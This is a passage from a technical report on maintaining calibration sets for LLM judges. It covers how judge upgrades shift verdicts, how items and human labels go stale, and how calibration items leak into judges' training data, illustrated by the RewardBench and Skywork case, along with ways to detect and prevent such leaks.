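Neither trial tested the order check. On single passes over the anchors, tau between the two GPT versions was 0.85, while repeated passes by the same version gave 0.89 and 0.92. As written, the order check would have required re-scoring before the team reached the scale check. A gap that small could be chance, so the rule needs a margin that allows for chance before a team can rely on it.

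The other thresholds also have limits. With 48 anchors, 12.5% disagreement is six items, and five are enough to exceed the 10% threshold. When the researchers repeated the GPT check on random subsets of the anchors, they got the same verdict as the full set only about 70% of the time. The separation threshold flagged the collapsed Mistral model in only 51% of resampled anchor sets. The concentration of scores on one value was a much clearer warning, but that rule only suits judges with several possible scores, because a working pass-or-fail judge will nearly always give one of its two verdicts more than half the time.

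### Newer judges are not reliably better

A team might accept some disruption if newer models reliably judged better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this assumption on two upgrade paths. The first was four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the second was four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7.

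On three public sets where judges pick the better of two answers, the researchers compared each model with the next one on its path. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version brought gains that remained significant after correction for the 18 tests, on two of the sets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons showed a significant change or a difference of more than 2.2 percentage points.

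These tests could have missed small gains. LLMBar has 419 items, so if two versions differ in correctness on 10% of them, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change in accuracy of about 4 percentage points. The tests also didn't measure shifts in numerical scores, because the judges only picked winners.

Sunkavalli's essay data contain larger changes, in both directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores that averaged 45 points higher than Sonnet 4's and agreed more closely with people, while the much harsher Sonnet 4.6 agreed less closely than 4.5. Across the five version changes, agreement improved in two, fell in two and showed no clear change in one.

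The best judge also depends on the items. Yang and colleagues included two models from other families, and a different judge came first on each of the three sets of paired answers. Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank among 21 models could move by as many as 14 places from one benchmark to another. Stronger judges tend to have weaker biases, but Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped positions. A public benchmark score is therefore a poor substitute for testing a new judge on the team's own items.

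### Which items a set should contain

A calibration set for checking a replacement judge model needs clear cases, borderline cases and a random sample of ordinary work, because each can reveal changes that the others miss.

Clear cases are outputs that experts readily agree are good or bad. They show whether a new judge can still tell the two apart. A team has to choose them deliberately, because a set drawn without regard to type may not include enough of them. When Zhang and Yang drew sets of eight anchors this way, 62% of the sets lacked the sound and flawed items needed to calculate how well a judge separates the two. But clear cases are poor at detecting small changes, since two quite different judges may both get them right.

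Work on ranking AI models illustrates why items that are too easy are less useful. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks that compare every model with one reference model, which they call the "anchor" (this report uses the word differently). They tried 22 reference models on 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on about 500 prompts, so those prompts were of little use for ranking the others. With o3 as the reference, 45% of comparisons helped to tell two models apart, compared with 61% with the mid-ranked o3 Mini. When the models under test are all strong, the reference has to be stronger too.

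By analogy, borderline outputs should be the most sensitive to a change of judge, because a small change in score can move them across the pass mark. There is little direct evidence for this, since Zhang and Yang's anchors had no borderline group. A shortage of borderline items might explain why the two GPT versions disagreed on far fewer decisions on the anchors than on the pool.

Borderline items also need more careful labels, because people may reasonably disagree about them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that best matched a single "correct" label for each comment performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that accepted several reasonable ratings. A team can ask its graders to mark every verdict they would accept, then count a new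 judge's verdict as wrong only if it is not among them.

The random sample shows how large a change will be in ordinary use, and it should cover the full range of difficulty. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Yanran Li, 2026) studied a related problem, converting the votes of many judges into accurate probabilities. A correction fitted on hard items cut a standard measure of error on easy items from 4.92 to 0.075, while a correction fitted on easy items cut the error on hard items only from 3.49 to 0.49.

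Clear and borderline items can be few, but the random sample should be larger. If two versions of the judge disagree on 10% of ordinary decisions, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 6 percentage points with a sample of 24 and about 2 with a sample of 200. Because averages depend on the mix of items, the team should report results for each group separately and use only the random sample to estimate average shifts or fit corrections.

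## How items and labels go out of date

Even a random sample of ordinary work represents only the period it came from. Later, users ask for different things, new systems answer them, and people change their idea of a good answer. A calibration set can therefore go stale even if the judge stays the same and none of the set's items leak, and re-scoring the set won't reveal this.

### New kinds of request

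Suppose a company builds a calibration set when all its customers' questions are about billing, and its judge agrees with people on 95% of the answers. The company then launches an app, and customers start asking for technical help. On those answers the judge agrees with people only 60% of the time. Once technical questions make up 40% of traffic, true agreement is

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%

The frozen set contains only billing questions, so it still reads 95%.

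Each 10-point rise in the share of new questions lowers agreement by 3.5 points. At a 40% share, a random sample of about 30 newly labelled items has an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At a 10% share, true agreement is 91.5%, and the same chance of detection requires about 360 items, even if the original 95% figure is exact. A team that knows about the new questions needs fewer labels if it samples them separately. With 50 labelled technical answers, the standard error for that group is about 7 points. If the group makes up 10% of traffic, this adds only 0.7 points of error to the overall estimate. Reweighting the old items cannot replace this sampling, because billing questions don't show how the judge handles technical ones.

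Gaps this large occur in practice. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges with a basic prompt were 96.6% accurate overall, but only 61.8% accurate on items classed as "ambiguous". The error counts imply that this group made up about 8% of the items. If that share grew to 40%, the same judges would be right about 84% of the time.

Agreement with people can also fall because the share of bad outputs has risen. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted over 96% of the good feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the bad. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would agree with people on 89% of outputs if 90% of the outputs were good, but on only 68% if 60% were good. A team that sees agreement fall should therefore check sensitivity and specificity before concluding that the judge handles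 the new outputs differently.

### Newer systems that fail in new ways

The requests may stay the same while the systems answering them improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how this affects judges. They sorted nine open-weight models into a "weak" group, mostly older, and a "strong" group, mostly newer. The weak models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and the strong ones 42% to 50%.

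Each test item paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same model to the same question, and the judge had to pick the correct one. It scored a point only if it picked correctly with the responses in both orders, so independent guesses would score 25%. The researchers trained three models as judges, using three training methods, once on weak responses and once on strong ones. They repeated the experiment with two of the judges on multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

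The table gives the range of differences in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Measure | Comparison | Maths | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | Judges trained on weak responses: accuracy on strong responses minus accuracy on weak ones | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Benefit of retraining | Accuracy on strong responses: judges trained on strong minus judges trained on weak | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
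| Backward compatibility | Accuracy on weak responses: judges trained on strong minus judges trained on weak | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
| Generalisation to new questions | Accuracy on questions absent from training minus accuracy on questions used in training, with new responses to both | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

Every judge trained on responses from older, weaker models did worse on responses from newer, stronger ones. The largest fall, from 71.4% to 65.2%, was in a 24-billion-parameter judge of maths. A team that checked this judge only on the older responses would have overstated its accuracy on the newer ones by about 6 points. Both test sets used the same questions, so harder questions cannot explain the fall. Training on old responses explains at most part of it, since the same models lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on maths without any training as judges. Stronger models' mistakes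 seem to be harder to spot.

The gap between familiar and new questions was often larger. The untrained models scored almost the same on both groups of maths questions, so most of the gap came from training on the questions. A calibration set that shares questions with a judge's training data can therefore overstate the judge's accuracy on new requests, even if none of the responses overlap. The models in this study are far behind current ones. Its strong models were also both newer and better, so the figures reflect differences in capability more than the passage of time.

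People also find better outputs harder to grade. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, an automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Both figures were highest for the less capable models, whose work was easiest to tell apart from a professional's. When a judge agrees with people less often on a newer system's outputs, the team should check whether agreement between people has fallen by as much.

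The kinds of mistake that systems make also change. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) combined nine labelled datasets and found that the mix of error types had shifted between earlier summarisers and the newest ones of the time. Automatic checks for factual errors generally did worse on the newest ones. An unchanged judge can miss a new type of error completely. Li built the simulated system declines described earlier from such outputs, which the cheap judge scored high and the strong judge scored low.

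Rechecking a judge on a new system's outputs need not take many labels. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) rechecked an existing judge for use on five newer models with 150 labelled responses. Of these, 105 were chosen before any of the judge's verdicts were seen and covered every model, prompt condition and subject area. The other 45 were more challenging. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 5 in the study, the paper added 21 labelled responses, which are enough to expose only a large problem.

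### A changed human standard

Grading is part of what makes people revise their standards. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift". They watched nine developers create automatic checks for an AI system that picked out well-known names from tweets. Some developers added criteria when they saw an unexpected type of bad output. Others reinterpreted existing criteria. Two first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which *most* items were proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

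These sessions lasted 75 minutes at most, so they show that criteria change early on but not whether they later settle. A team building a calibration set can account for the early changes by regrading the first items after finishing the last ones.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for change over a longer period. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two unnamed models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". They examined 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, on an average of 17%. In 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Returning voters became harsher over time, and new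 voters started out harsher than earlier newcomers had.

Visitors wrote new prompts each time, so harder prompts could explain part of the change, but adjusting for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length reduced the trend only to 1.6 points a month. Choices between two answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that named a winner showed no trend, which suggests that pass-or-fail labels go stale sooner than labels recording which of two answers is better.

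Over a few weeks, raters' ordinary inconsistency can be much larger than any trend in their ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a 10-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no real shift. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's score had to change by more than 4.4 points to be distinguishable from their normal inconsistency.

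Between the two rounds, the team tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new choices scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the unchanged idea's score had risen by more than that. Subtracting that rise gave a corrected estimate of −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The interval includes the original 0.29, so the tuning may still have helped.

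Evidence from exam marking is thinner. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which instructors updated their rubrics as they came across common errors, and Zhang and colleagues cite a study of essay assessment as evidence that the same marker can give identical text different scores. Neither finding shows that markers become steadily harsher or more lenient over months.

When a team adopts a new standard, rewriting the rubric may not be enough to make the judge follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations and reversed the meaning of the rubric while leaving the answers unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 17% of the pairs involving one model, Gemma, and 32% of those involving another, Llama. A small model wrote the reversed rubrics, and some may have been faulty. Even so, the gap is too wide for a team to assume that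 new instructions have worked, so it needs to check the judge against items labelled under the new standard.

### Labels that were always wrong and labels that became wrong

A new label for an old item may differ from the original because the first grader made a mistake, or because the label was right at the time but the facts or the policy have since changed. For example, an answer that gives the correct tax threshold for 2025 may be wrong in 2026.

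If a label was always wrong, it distorted every earlier measurement, so the team should correct it and recalculate those figures. If it became wrong later, it was a fair test until the change, so the team should keep it for earlier results and add a new, dated label for later ones.

Outdated labels can also reverse a comparison between judges. Suppose 8 labels in a set of 100 have become wrong. An old judge gives the outdated verdict on all 8, a new judge gives the current one, and each makes 5 mistakes on the other 92 items. The old judge scores 95% and the new one 87% against the stored labels, but these scores are reversed once the 8 labels are updated.

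A grader can separate the two cases by judging whether each output was acceptable on the date of the original label and whether it is acceptable now. For factual matters, dated references help. The benchmark in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) stores a current and a superseded answer for each question in medicine, law, software and policy. The sorting is still difficult. Two PhD students who classified 200 AI responses as timely, superseded or unclear initially agreed on only 76%. Matters of taste have no such reference, so the team has to keep its old grading guidelines and reapply them.

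### Items that every judge now gets right

As judges improve, more items in a fixed set become saturated, meaning they are so easy that they no longer distinguish between judges. Their labels are still correct, but they push every judge's score towards 100% and make differences on harder items look smaller in the overall score. If 140 of 200 items are saturated, a 10-point difference between two judges on the other 60 becomes a 3-point difference overall.

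The error counts in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* show how common such items can be. All the judges' errors fell in two groups, "nearly agree" and "ambiguous", which made up about 30% of the items, so the other 70% produced no errors. At default settings, GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost identical overall accuracy (96.7% and 96.5%), but GLM-5.3 did better on the "nearly agree" items (99.2% to 94.4%) and worse on the ambiguous ones (60.3% to 70.2%). The gap on the ambiguous items comes from 14 items and could be chance, but overall accuracy would hide it either way.

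A perfect result on easy items is weak evidence of how well a judge will do on harder ones. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, required five judges to pass a test of 30 clearly good or clearly bad items before using them. To pass, a judge had to rank no bad item above its good counterpart and tie on at most one pair. On real news summaries, the same judges' average scores had a Kendall's tau of about 0.5 with expert ratings, which means they ordered roughly three pairs in four the way the experts did.

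A team can keep some saturated items as clear cases and turn others into harder items by making a small edit that changes the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on scientific claims. When an edit changed the wording but not the meaning, the judges kept their verdict about 95% of the time. When a small edit made a claim broader or more certain than its evidence allowed, the judges changed their verdict only 32% of the time. People need to confirm the correct verdict for each edited item.

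### Telling a stale set from a worse judge

To find out why agreement has changed, a team needs new human labels on both old and current outputs. It combines a fresh sample of current outputs with a random sample of the old calibration items in one batch. The old items should be real outputs, since constructed anchors can overstate a shift. Graders apply the current guidelines without seeing the old labels, the dates or the judge's verdicts, and the current judge scores the same batch.

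| Judge's verdicts on old items | New labels on old items | Judge's agreement with people on the fresh sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Match the old labels | As high as on old items | The set is still current |
| Unchanged | Match the old labels | Lower | New kinds of request or failure |
| Unchanged, and nearly perfect for every judge tested | Match the old labels | Lower, with clear differences between judges | Saturated items |
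| Unchanged | Differ, mostly in one direction | Lower | The human standard or the facts have changed |
| Unchanged | Differ in both directions | Hard to interpret | Inconsistent graders or vague guidelines |
| Changed | Match the old labels | Lower | The judge has become worse |
| Changed | Differ, mostly in one direction | High | The judge has moved with the standard |

New labels help to separate causes that act at the same time. Suppose an unchanged judge agreed with the original labels on 95% of the old items. It now agrees with the new labels on 88% of those items and on 80% of a fresh sample. Of the 15-point fall, 7 points come from changed labels and 8 from changes in the work being judged. Breaking down the disagreements in the fresh sample by type of request and system version then shows where the judge needs attention.

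Some labels will change by chance, so the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If graders relabel 200 items and 30 labels change, 15 from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass, ordinary inconsistency could explain the changes. If 25 go from pass to fail and only 5 the other way, the standard has probably become stricter, because the net change of 20 labels is more than three times its standard error (√30, or about 5.5).

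The new graders need to be the same kind of people as the original ones. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not rating at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others' ratings. A team that used experts for its first set of labels and crowdworkers for its second would see a large apparent change in the human standard even if nobody had changed their mind.

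Good results on old items and poor results on fresh ones can also mean that the judge has overfitted to the set or that the items have leaked. To check, the team can label unused archived outputs from the same period as the old items. If the judge does as well on these as on the old items, the work has changed since then. If it does worse, its score on the old items was probably inflated.

Agreement among several AI judges cannot replace the new human labels. Han and Kim rewrote the parts of a rubric on which their five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with one another by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, but did not detectably change their agreement with the experts.

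## How calibration items leak into judges

Even an up-to-date, correctly labelled calibration set can overstate how well a judge works if the judge's training data or prompt contains the items. Items leaked into training data can affect a judge only when a developer trains it further or replaces the model. This kind of leakage therefore tends to appear with a new version, when a team most needs its calibration items.

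### Routes into a judge

Calibration items leak most simply through public release, because developers train language models on web text, which can include a published set and its labels. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested judges of search results on public collections with human relevance labels, and acknowledges that the judges may have seen those labels in training. If they did, the judges' agreement with people could partly reflect memory. The study also used rewritten passages that are unlikely to have appeared in training data, and argues that memory of particular items cannot fully explain the biases it found.

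Withdrawing a set does not remove copies and discussions of it. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test of language models. For 13.8% of the questions, the search results contained the correct answer and at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. Some of these pages may be teaching materials that the question writers drew on, but a model trained on them would still benefit.

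Items reach judges more directly through preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Developers use this data both to train judges and to test them. In *AMULET*, Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge on a public Anthropic preference set but could not determine whether OpenAI had trained the model on it. In long conversations, GPT-4o picked the preferred answer in both presentation orders 57.6% of the time on the set's training portion and 55.7% on its test portion. A judge that had memorised most of the training labels would probably have scored far higher.

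A calibration item can also reach a judge through another model that has seen it and reproduces it, or a close variant, when writing synthetic training data for the judge. This can happen even if the judge's developer never handled the original set. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, call this indirect contamination and describe it as hard to trace. They also note that some developers train on users' conversations, which may include test items.

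The last way calibration items leak is through the judge's own prompt. If a team pastes 5 of its 50 items into the prompt as worked examples, the judge will probably get those 5 right. If it does, and it agrees with people on 36 of the other 45 (80%), the team will measure agreement on 41 of 50 (82%). This leak is the easiest to correct because the team knows which items to leave out of the score.

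### Leaked text and leaked labels

The effect of a leak depends on which parts of an item the judge's training data contained.

| What leaked | What the judge may have learned | Effect on measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The subject matter, and perhaps the right answers | Uncertain, often small |
| Prompts and the outputs to be graded | The wording of the outputs | Uncertain |
| Items with their labels | The correct verdicts | Higher on those items, even if the judge grades poorly |

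Leaked prompts can matter even if the answers and labels stay private. Singh and colleagues found that trained judges usually do better on questions from their training data, even when the responses are new. What a judge learns about those questions may not help it grade other work. Leaked labels are more damaging because the judge can repeat a verdict without assessing the output.

### How memorised labels hide a worse judge

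Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of 200 anchors before its provider replaces the model. The new version has memorised the labels of 40% of the anchors, and its agreement on other work has fallen to 75%. On the anchors, the team measures

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%

and sees no change. More generally, if the judge has memorised a share *m* of the labels and its agreement on other items is *a*, measured agreement is *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*. Memorising 25% of the labels is enough to hide a fall from 85% to 80%. Memorising 10% hides only part of the larger fall, so a drop of 10 points looks like one of 7.5.

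Comparing individual verdicts can reveal changes that don't affect the total score. If the old judge did equally well on both groups of anchors, it was right on 68 of the 80 that the new version memorised and on 102 of the other 120. The new version is right on all 80 and on 90 of the 120. The total stays at 170, but at least 24 verdicts have changed. The two versions therefore grade differently, but leakage may not be the reason, since any replacement of the judge changes some verdicts.

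To detect the fall in agreement, the team needs labelled items that the new judge cannot have seen. If these items are as difficult as the anchors, about 110 of them give the team an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 85% to 75%.

### RewardBench and the Skywork training data

The best-documented case of leakage involves reward models, which are judges trained to give each answer a single score. Developers use these scores to train other AI systems. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a public test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the model passes if it scores the better answer higher.

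In September 2024, Skywork AI released a training set of about 82,000 answer pairs. By October, a reward model trained on it led the RewardBench leaderboard. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the RewardBench team then told Skywork that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test.

The overlap came mainly from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset that supplied a third of Skywork's pairs. Its creators gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model made up a user prompt and then answered it. The RewardBench team suspected that Meta had trained Llama on some of RewardBench's prompts, which Llama then reproduced. Meta could have done this without using RewardBench itself, because some of the prompts came from popular training sets such as Alpaca. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, a blog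 post, quotes Nathan Lambert of the RewardBench team as calling this explanation likely but in need of closer examination.

Skywork used a script from the RewardBench team to measure the overlap. The script looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words. Two other widely used preference sets also had many matches.

| Training set | Training prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
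|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

Skywork removed the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra. This cut the number of matching training prompts by 92%, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only 32%, because a RewardBench prompt still counts if even one match remains.

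After retraining on the cleaned data, the smaller model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger one's from 93.8% to 94.3%. Removing all the remaining matches gave almost the same results. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had preference labels that conflicted with RewardBench's. The overall gains could also be due to chance, since scores in individual categories moved in both directions. The larger model gained 2.0 points on reasoning and lost 1.5 on difficult chat questions.

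Another reason the leak did no visible harm is that the overlap was in the prompts. Llama wrote new answers to them, and another reward model, ArmoRM, decided which answer was better. The case therefore shows how easily prompts can spread through synthetic data, but it provides little evidence of how much leaked labels would inflate a score.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased messages from real chatbot users. They also checked the prompts for overlap with 20 widely used tests of language models. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

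The new test is harder, so that drop does not measure leakage. On most items, the judge has to pick the one correct answer out of four. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 94% of pairs would pick the correct answer over all three wrong ones only 83% of the time. The new test also uses material chosen to be more challenging.

The two versions of Skywork's larger model offer a better comparison. The original scored half a point below the cleaned version on RewardBench and half a point above it on RewardBench 2 (75.8% against 75.3%). Neither difference suggests that the overlapping prompts inflated the original's score. If they had, the original should have led on RewardBench and lost that lead on RewardBench 2.

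Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two tests were less closely related for outside developers' models than for models the researchers had trained. This may be a sign that outside developers fitted their models to the first test, which can happen through repeated scoring even if no text leaks. The new prompts are protected only temporarily, because the researchers planned to publish the data, and published prompts can enter training data.

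### Recognising an item is not proof of training

Zhang and Yang looked for signs of exposure by asking each judge they compared whether it recognised a research proposal, then checking its claim against the title of the original paper. Qwen 3.5 recognised 12% of the proposals and Qwen 3.6 recognised 29%. The title check was necessary because 36% of the time Gemma 3 claimed to recognise proposals it could not identify.

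A judge could pass this check without having trained on the proposal. Its training data might include a published version of the paper or a discussion of it, or it might infer the title from the proposal's content. Even a judge trained on the paper might not have trained on the reviewers' ratings, which served as the human labels.

The gap between the two Qwen versions' scores was 0.155 standard deviations wider on proposals that Qwen 3.6 recognised. But these proposals were also older, and reviewers had rated them higher, at 5.08 on average against 3.72 for the rest. The gap was wider on highly rated proposals in general, which could explain part of the extra 0.155. Hiding the titles cut recognition from 29% to 3%, but the effect on scores was too uncertain to show whether recognition itself widened the gap.

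The proposals from 2026 were submitted after the models' training data ended. On these, Qwen 3.6 was 0.29 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor, compared with 0.33 for the whole pool. Seeing the proposals in training therefore cannot explain most of the shift.

### Preference leakage is a separate problem

Preference leakage occurs when a judge favours an AI system because the judge is related to the model that wrote the system's training data. The two may be the same model, belong to the same family, or be directly linked, for example because one was trained on the other's outputs. This can happen without any calibration item leaking, because the graded system picks up the style of the model that wrote its training data, and the judge favours that style.

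In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of two smaller "student" models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the students.

The bias score compares how often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge with how often it wins when the other student's teacher is. If both students win 60% of contests under their own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. The table averages the results from two sets of test questions.

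| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in both pairings that included Gemini and close to zero in the third, so a relationship between judge and teacher does not always distort the results. In further tests, the bias grew with the share of synthetic data in a student's training and was strongest in the smallest students. By contrast, larger models usually memorise more leaked items than smaller ones.

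Keeping a calibration set secret does not prevent preference leakage. To detect it, a team needs to include human-labelled outputs from systems related to the judge and from unrelated ones, then check whether the judge rates the related systems more generously than people do.

Labels written by an AI model can bias the set itself in a similar way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided which answer was better for some of the difficult chat prompts in RewardBench. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, which may match the labels without having seen any of the items.

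### Tests for leakage

Each of the main tests for leakage can raise false alarms and miss real cases.

| Test | What the team needs | Other explanations for a positive result | Why it can miss leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The judge's training data | Common phrases or shared sources | The leaked copy has different wording |
| Completion of hidden text | Access to the judge | The missing text is easy to guess | The judge learned from the item without memorising its wording |
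| Probability of the text | The probabilities the judge assigns to words | The text is simple or typical | One exposure among vast amounts of text leaves little trace |
| Comparison with unseen items | Rewritten or new items of equal difficulty | The unseen items are harder | The sample is small, or the new items have leaked too |

Overlap tests are the most direct way to detect leaks, and developers often run them before training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes software that looks for shared runs of 8 and 13 words and compares passages by meaning, which can catch rewording. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviews the closest matches and rates how serious each one is. The process compares only the prompts in the training data, so it would miss labels that appear only in the model's replies.

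A team that uses someone else's model usually cannot run such a test. Fu and colleagues checked the ten leading models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none of their developers had disclosed the training data.

Completion tests need only access to the judge, but their results depend heavily on what counts as a match. Reddy and Karmakar hid either a wrong answer option or a single word from each MMLU question and asked six models to restore it. They flagged a question if the model recovered the exact word or at least half of the wording of the option. On average, this flagged 72.5% of questions, compared with 13.8% in the web search. But a model can often guess a missing word from its context. Restoring a hidden option exactly is stronger evidence of memory, and the models did this only 14.2% of the time. Failure to restore the text is weak evidence that a model hasn't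 seen it, since models often need to see a passage many times before they can repeat it word for word.

Probability tests are based on the assumption that a model assigns higher probability to text from its training data than to other text. Fu and colleagues tried several of these tests and measured how often each gave the more suspicious score to the seen item in a random pair of one seen and one unseen item. Guessing would score 50%. On data from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the tests averaged between 49% and 53% across the datasets reported. Results on data from fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage, varied widely. One test reached 99.4% on a medical dataset, but on other datasets the tests did little better than guessing. Leaks through the preference data used to fine-tune a judge may therefore be easier to detect than leaks through web text.

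The tests also produced misleading results when the seen and unseen items came from different fields, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers, identified eight assumptions behind the tests, and concluded that six can fail. The other two were hard to check because of the conditions they depend on.

Comparing accuracy on original and reworded items tests whether familiarity with the wording affects performance. In Reddy and Karmakar's study, average accuracy on 100 questions fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the new wording described key terms indirectly. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.6 points for GPT-4o to a loss of 14.6 points for two other models. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on a set with simpler rewording. Some of the differences may therefore be due to changes in difficulty or to chance.

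For a judge, the earlier check on unused archived outputs avoids the need for rewriting, provided that nobody has published them. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of the calibration items and 75% of the unused ones, the earlier formula can be turned around to estimate the share of memorised labels:

m = (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 40%

With 200 items in each group, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so the estimate is rough. It also assumes that leakage rather than overfitting caused the whole gap.

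## How to keep calibration items hidden

Every check for leakage is easier if the team still has labelled items that the judge has never seen. To keep items unseen, the team has to hide them from the staff who tune the judge, the company that hosts the judge model, outside firms that handle the labels, and developers who collect training data from the web. Each protection covers only some of these groups.

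| Protection | Whom it keeps out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Limited staff access | People who tune the judge | Someone with access copies an item into a prompt, a shared document or a chatbot |
| Labels stored apart from items | Anyone who sees only the items | The right verdict may be obvious from the item |
| Private set run by a third party | The team and the public | The third party may suffer a breach or depend on a company with an interest in the results |
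| Contract against retention or training | The provider's future models | The provider makes a mistake or changes its terms |
| Locally run judge | The model's developer | The team can use only models with downloadable weights |
| Encrypted or isolated evaluation | The provider, even while its model grades the items | The provider has to support it |
| Partial publication | The public, for the unpublished part | Developers may train on the published part |

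### Staff access and separate labels

A team can split the scoring between two programs. The first sends each item to the judge under a random identifier and records the verdict. The second stores the human labels, compares them with the verdicts and reports the agreement. The staff who tune the judge don't need access to either program's data, and whoever operates the first program never handles a label.

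Small details can reveal an item's label, such as a file name like "fail_017" or a list with all the good outputs first. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, generates its hidden items from a secret key, which is kept out of item names, run records and logs.

Storing labels separately from the items protects borderline items better than clear ones, because anyone who reads an obviously bad answer can guess its label. It still limits the damage if someone copies the item file to the wrong place, because the file contains no verdicts for a judge to memorise in training.

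### What an API judge has to receive

Many teams reach their judge through an API, so each check sends the provider the output being graded, usually with the user's request and the rubric. As *TRUCE* (2024) points out, anyone who tests a model this way has to trust its owner not to train on the test. But the team doesn't need to send the human labels, so if it scores 200 anchors every month, it can expose only their text each time.

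Labels reach the provider only if someone sends them. Worked examples in a prompt include labels by design. An employee also discloses a label by pasting a disputed item into a chatbot and explaining why the judge was wrong.

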